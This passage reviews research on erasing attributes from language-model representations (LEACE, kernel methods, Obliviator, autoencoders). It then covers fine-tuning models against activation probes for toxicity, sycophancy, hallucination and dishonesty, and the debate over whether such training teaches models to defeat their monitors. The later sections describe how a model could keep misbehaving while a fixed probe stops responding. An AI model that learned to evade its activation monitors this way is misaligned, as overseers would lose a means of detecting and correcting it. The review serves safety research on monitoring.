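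The theorem also covers mean projection, which explains an earlier result. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one mean projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of iterative projection at preventing linear probes from predicting gender, and it disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar difference when they erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

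They also erased gender from BERT's features of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they refitted the profession classifier.

### What equal averages leave open

The theorem doesn't cover a threshold chosen for accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose a single feature is always 0 when s = 0. When s = 1, it is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest. The feature averages zero in both groups, so LEACE would leave it unchanged and the best logistic probe would give every example the same probability. But if the groups are equally large, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% of examples correctly. As with the xor features, the logistic probe can't use this threshold because the rare errors would add too much to its loss.

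Nonlinear probes may succeed for the same reason as in the earlier xor and spread examples, where the averages were equal from the start.

LEACE's guarantee is also almost entirely about readable information. In the four-case example, LEACE made the two groups' points coincide, so no probe of any kind could succeed. The vectors of real texts rarely coincide after the edit, because they would have to differ only along the few removed directions. If every text had its own vector before the edit, each almost certainly still has its own afterwards, and the vectors' mutual information with the attribute is then unchanged.

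### Kernel probes

One way to cover more probes is to apply linear erasure in a larger space. As Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, a kernel is a measure of similarity between two vectors x and y that equals the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) for some map Φ. For two features, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to a Φ with six coordinates, including the features' squares and their product, so a linear probe on Φ(z) is a quadratic probe on z. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to a Φ with infinitely many coordinates.

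Protection against probes that use one kernel doesn't necessarily extend to probes that use another. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability when s = 0. When s = 1, it is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so a quadratic probe trained on cross-entropy can do no better than ignoring it. A probe of degree 4 can classify every example correctly, because it can give ±1 a positive score and 0 and ±2 a negative one. Belrose and colleagues note that two papers on kernel methods, including *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, found that erasure fitted with one kernel does not generalise well to others.

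Even with a Gaussian kernel, kernel erasure doesn't stop every nonlinear probe. Two groups with the same average Φ(z) under this kernel must have identical distributions, but erasure edits Φ(z), and equal averages of the edited vectors stop only linear probes on those vectors. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a probe can apply another nonlinear function to the edited vectors.

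### Obliviator and the cost across language models

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, therefore uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure the dependence between the eraser's final output and the attribute. For an attribute with two values, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between the two groups' averages of Φ(output). With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the output and the attribute are independent.

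Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original features and, if available, the task labels. Second, it looks for functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute and covary as much as possible with what should be kept. These functions become the input to the next round.

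To test the result, Akbari and colleagues trained ten probes, some of them networks with two hidden layers and the others support vector machines (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel, and reported the best score. When they replaced the repeated rounds with a single larger network, the neural probes fell to chance while an SVM still scored around 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes matched the SVM. The attribute had been present before the reduction, but the neural probes had missed it because the features were hard to train on, so it was important to use both kinds of probe.

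On biographies, GPT-2's features lost about as much profession accuracy as BERT's for a given reduction in gender accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost less, and DeepSeek lost little even at full erasure when Obliviator could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a model has entangled gender and profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between them. This is a plausible explanation for the differences between models, but Zhao and Gordon's bound still implies some minimum loss of accuracy wherever the task and the attribute are correlated.

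Their test on tweets shows the effect of such a correlation. They erased race from DeepMoji's features until a probe for race scored 55%. With balanced data, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

Obliviator has no proof that its training makes the representation independent of the attribute. The optimisation is non-convex, and Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for nonlinear erasure as an open problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, no tractable edit can stop every nonlinear probe from reading the attribute and leave the other features intact, because the attribute could be present in encrypted form.

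### A theorem about what survives

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a language model's features Z into a code T of 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs Z from T and the attribute label S. Because the decoder receives S separately, T doesn't need to contain it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between T and S, so training needs no adversary or task labels.

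Their main theorem assumes that T is independent of S and that the decoder reconstructs Z perfectly. It also assumes that Z is an invertible function of S and some other variable that is independent of S. Since T depends only on Z,

I(Z;T) = I(S;T) + H(Z|S) − H(Z|T,S)

Independence makes the first term on the right zero and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, which leaves H(Z|S). This is the most information that any code computed from Z and independent of S can retain.

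The theorem assumes independence, so it cannot be evidence that the attribute is gone. It proves that if the attribute is gone and the reconstruction is perfect, nothing else has been lost. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not meet these conditions. The assumption about the other variable is also unrealistic for biographies, where profession and gender are correlated.

The rest of their case is empirical. The table shows their comparison with Obliviator on biographies, with gender accuracy about the same for both methods. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels.

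| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession before erasure | Profession after Obliviator | Profession after the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | about 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not given | 56–65% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | about 81% |

The result for each method is the best of five training runs, so a typical run would look somewhat worse. The Llama results are also for weaker erasure than the others.

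Their main probe was a network with five hidden layers. As a check, they attacked the codes computed from BERT's features with three other kinds of probe:

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
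| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Most of these scores are close to the guessing baseline. The exception is race in the mention tweets, where nearest neighbours beat that baseline by 7.2 points and the network beat it by only 2.8.

Simai and colleagues also tested whether the codes are independent of race without using a probe. They computed the HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with the values after shuffling the race labels. If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance at the 5% level. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 20 tests on either data set rejected it for the codes, while all of them rejected it for BERT's original features. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 rejected it for the codes on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. The codes are therefore not independent of race, but the dependence is too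 weak for this test to detect with 1,000 tweets.

### Comparison with adversarial training

For linear probes, adversarial training approximates a solution that LEACE computes exactly with a formula. RLACE, an earlier method, learns a linear projection by training it adversarially against a linear classifier. When Belrose and colleagues ran RLACE on BERT's features of the biographies, it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction almost to chance. LEACE reduced it to chance and was about 100 times faster.

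Training against an adversary with hidden layers targets a larger family of probes than LEACE covers, but there is no proof that the finished encoder defeats them all. Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with five other methods, including Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' adversarial scrubbing. On fine-tuned BERT, after erasure with the best of the five, probes still predicted race at 12 and 13 points above chance on the two sets of tweets, and gender at 14 points above chance on the biographies. After erasure with Obliviator, the same probes scored close to chance. This is good evidence that adversarial scrubbing is not the best nonlinear eraser available, though both results were measured only with particular probes.

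Even LEACE's guarantee is only approximate on unseen data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the group averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. A logistic probe trained and tested on that data must fail, so its failure is no evidence about new data. On new data, the squared distance between the averages, in whitened units, is proportional to d/n for d features and n fitting examples, with a factor of about 4 for two groups of equal size. With BERT's 768 features and 10,000 examples, the distance is about 0.55 standard deviations. If the features are Gaussian, the best linear probe would then be right about 61% of the time, or 53.5% with 100,000 examples. Adversarial training has no comparable formula, so its leak on new data can only be measured.

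How much task accuracy a method loses depends on how much protection it provides. On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy by 2 points but protected only against linear probes. Simai and colleagues' method lowered it by about 6.5 points and brought the accuracy of nonlinear probes close to chance. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training usually lowered task accuracy by two to three points, but their retrained probes still beat chance by 6 to 13 points.

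When the task and the attribute are correlated, erasure with a guarantee can also remove information about the task and still leave the attribute predictable. He et al. studied 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis is d higher, on average, when the lung has collapsed. Images with a tube would then average 0.77d more than the rest. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower. This makes the diagnosis harder to predict, and it lets anyone who knows the diagnosis use the score to predict whether the patient has a tube.

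In the experiments, chest tubes remained detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. The proposed alternative equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost task accuracy for linear classifiers, but it deliberately leaves in the features any information about the tube that the diagnosis carries. An adversary that sees only the features has the same problem as LEACE, because its objective also penalises that information.

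Later layers can rebuild an attribute after linear erasure, just as a decoder with hidden layers can after adversarial training against a logistic probe. By the data-processing inequality, this is ruled out only if everything the later layers receive is statistically independent of the attribute. In a transformer, that includes the representations of other tokens. Simai and colleagues edited the final layer of a language model because attention to unedited tokens would have partly undone an edit at an earlier layer.

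Belrose and colleagues erase the attribute at every layer. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited features to the second, fit it again there, and so on, because each edit changes the features that follow. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B in this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on that information. They suggest using the same procedure during training, but warn that gradient descent might make it ineffective by encoding the attribute in a completely nonlinear way.

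## Language models penalised by a fixed probe

LEACE edits the features of a finished model. Developers can also fine-tune a language model until a probe stops detecting something such as toxicity or dishonesty in its activations. They do this to change what the model writes, and hope the probe detects misbehaviour that the text alone does not reveal.

With this aim, developers want a retrained probe to succeed, because they can then still monitor the model. The danger is that the model behaves as before but the probe no longer responds. This is a particular risk with a fixed probe, because even a small shift in the features could defeat it.

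### A toxicity penalty on a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) experimented on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. They had it respond to toxic online comments, averaged its layer-20 activations over each response, and used a separate text classifier to label the responses as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 of these averages.

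In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ·p(h)

L_LM is the model's error in predicting the next token, h is the average activation on the training text, p(h) is a fixed probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and λ is 1. This loss penalises the answer "toxic" whether or not it is correct, unlike the adversarial losses in earlier sections.

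For a logistic probe with weights u, the derivative of the output p with respect to the activation h is p(1 − p)·u. The penalty therefore pushes every activation in the same direction, −u, regardless of the text. The push is weakest when p is near 0 or 1, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

The model also generates no text during this training. The first term rewards it for predicting toxic comments and the second for representing them as harmless, so neither directly rewards milder responses.

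The table shows the results of this experiment and of a second one, described below. The held-out probes come from the original model and were not used in the fine-tuning. The last three columns give AUCs.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
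| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before fine-tuning, 22% of the responses were toxic. Training on toxic comments raised this to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. That is a difference of three responses on 100 test prompts, and each rate has a standard error of almost five percentage points. An appendix reports 40% without a penalty and 37% with ten probes, for what appear to be the same settings. Raising λ to 1,000 gave between 34% and 39%, depending on how the ten probes were alternated or combined, so there is little evidence that the penalty changed the model's behaviour.

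The training probes' AUC fell slightly, and the retrained probes did about as well as without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz suggest that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores for all responses but mostly kept their order. AUC depends only on that order, so it can stay high even if the probe is useless at its old threshold. In the earlier two-feature example, adding 4 to z₁ cut the fixed probe's accuracy from 97.7% to 51.1%, but its AUC would stay at 0.998. Anyone using such a probe as a monitor would have to reset its threshold.

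Moving the activations along one probe's weights would also change the scores of held-out probes. The weights of Wehner and Fritz's ten probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so another probe's score would change by about a quarter as much on average, if the weight vectors are equally long.

### Using the score to choose outputs

In the second experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to choose between responses. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one, y⁺, and the one with the highest became the rejected one, y⁻. They then fine-tuned the model by direct preference optimisation, whose loss for each pair is

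−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is 0.1. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the model makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626.

This formula does not include the probe, so no gradient passes through the probe. If training shifts the layer-20 features but later layers compensate and keep the output probabilities the same, the preference loss does not change. The same shift would have lowered the penalty in the first experiment. The model can lower the preference loss only by changing how likely it is to write particular responses. It can still learn the probe's mistakes, because a toxic response that the probe scored as harmless may be the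 preferred one.

Preference training reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14% when one probe chose the pairs, to 15% when ten probes did, and to 11% when the text classifier did. Retrained probes detected toxicity much better after training on the probes' choices (0.926 and 0.992) than after training on the classifier's (0.770). Wehner and Fritz hypothesise that the model keeps the features the probe reads because they help it distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

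The gap could also come from the test. The same text classifier chose the pairs in one condition and labelled the test responses in every condition. Training on those pairs may have removed the responses the classifier scored as clearly toxic and left borderline ones, which would be harder for any probe to classify. The new probes would also have fewer toxic examples to learn from. If each trained on 500 responses, as the original ones did, an 11% toxicity rate would give it only about 55.

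All these results come from one random seed, with two held-out and two retrained probes per condition, and Wehner and Fritz warn that they are noisy. On a test set of 100 responses, 11 of them toxic, an AUC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Even the drop in toxic responses from 23% to 14% is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of responses are independent. The experiment supports the conclusion that retrained probes can still work after such training more strongly than the conclusion that one method preserves them better than another.

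An earlier study avoided changing any weights. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They placed a linear probe inside a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and subtracted the probe's sycophancy score S from the reward R:

R̂ = R − λS

They chose λ so that, across responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. Another language model then wrote up to 32 responses to each question, and they kept the one with the highest R̂.

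A probe trained only on opinion questions would have learned to penalise any agreement with the user. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with a correct answer, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the model were wrong.

To measure the effect, they asked for feedback on 300 poems, varying whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. GPT-4 judged how often each claim made the feedback more positive than it was when the user gave no opinion. As they chose from more responses, the gap between the two frequencies grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without the probe, and the penalty reduced it further.

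GPT-4 judged the text without using the probe, so its judgments are reasonable evidence that the selected responses were less sycophantic. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a probe under training, because neither the reward model nor the model writing the responses changed.

### A probe on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, changed the weights of the model that wrote the responses, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims. One pair of probes identified claims likely to be false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and another pair of probes scored its retractions and corrections. These scores, combined with checks on clarity and relevance, became the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes responses with high rewards more likely.

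The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The copy always computes the same activations for the same text, so the trained model can't increase its reward by changing its own features. But the copy may miss features that the trained model has learned since.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary writing. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the response more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model, without reinforcement learning, hallucinated about 31% less with the same detection and inserted corrections.

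The trained model made about as many claims as before, 63.4 per response compared with 63.6, so it had not reduced hallucinations by saying less. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but caution that more training might change this.

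### Probes that keep up with the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which earlier sections used to show how activations can cross a fixed boundary, also compared fixed probes with updated ones. The models wrote new responses at every training step, and gradients passed through the probes into the models' weights. A second loss term kept the models close to their original behaviour on harmless requests.

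With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell much further. Training with updated probes also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its own stated beliefs, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that new linear probes trained on the resulting models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99.

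This differs from most of the experiments on tweets and photographs, where training against an updated adversary made the attribute harder to read. The reason may be that a language model can change its text as well as its representations. An encoder that receives a finished tweet can defeat a strong adversary only by representing the two groups alike, whereas a language model can also write a different response while still distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

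The main comparison is limited, however, because the fresh probes classified existing labelled texts. Their success shows that the models still represented harmfulness in those texts, but it does not show that a probe would catch the harmful responses the models still produced.

The improvement in harmlessness also had side effects. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often instead reinterpreted the request as a harmless one or produced disrupted text, especially the model based on Mistral 7B. The probe loss does not specify what a good response looks like. The honesty experiments did not have this problem, and the responses remained coherent.

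### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics oppose any training on internal signals because a model trained against a monitor can learn to make that monitor fail. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". It also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's outputs. Byrnes agrees with both about current language models.

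The critics want to reserve probes for testing, so that developers who train only on outputs can still inspect the activations to see whether good behaviour is genuine. If developers also train on the activations, a clean probe result may mean either that the model has improved or that the probe has stopped working, and they may have no independent test to distinguish the two.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that the potential benefits of training on model internals justify research, though he does not know whether training the most advanced models this way would do more good than harm. Some goals, such as acting for the right reasons or behaving well even when no one is watching, may be easier to specify from activations than from text. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental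 reason to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. He also questions how much there is to lose, since he does not think current lie detectors are reliable enough to trust.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that developers would probably use a method that seemed to stop a model from cheating unless someone had shown that it spoiled their detectors. The commenter thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda agreed that it is a priority to find out how dangerous the methods are, but pointed out that nonlinear probes or other tools may still work after a method breaks linear probes.

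The debate followed criticism of Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, for planning to guide training with interpretability, the study of what a network's internal values represent. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview, Goodfire's researchers accepted that their techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models. They also said that details such as the use of a frozen copy matter. Byrnes makes a related exception to his own objection for a system in which the reward changes the system's desires but does not directly change the beliefs that the detector reads. He adds that it could still fail in less direct ways.

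None of these experiments properly tests the main promised benefit, correcting behaviour that outputs do not reveal. Toxicity is easy to detect in text, as Wehner and Fritz acknowledge. The honesty test comes closer, but it compares an answer given under pressure with a belief the model states elsewhere, and both are outputs.

The evidence on the main risk is more direct, though it comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nanda worried more about updated probes than fixed ones because he expected repeated updates to produce features that no new probe could easily read. In the later results for harmfulness and honesty, however, training against updated probes changed the behaviour and left the property readable to fresh linear probes, while training against fixed probes did not change the behaviour. Nanda could still be right about longer training, since he expects the damage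 to build up as developers keep updating the probe and training against it.
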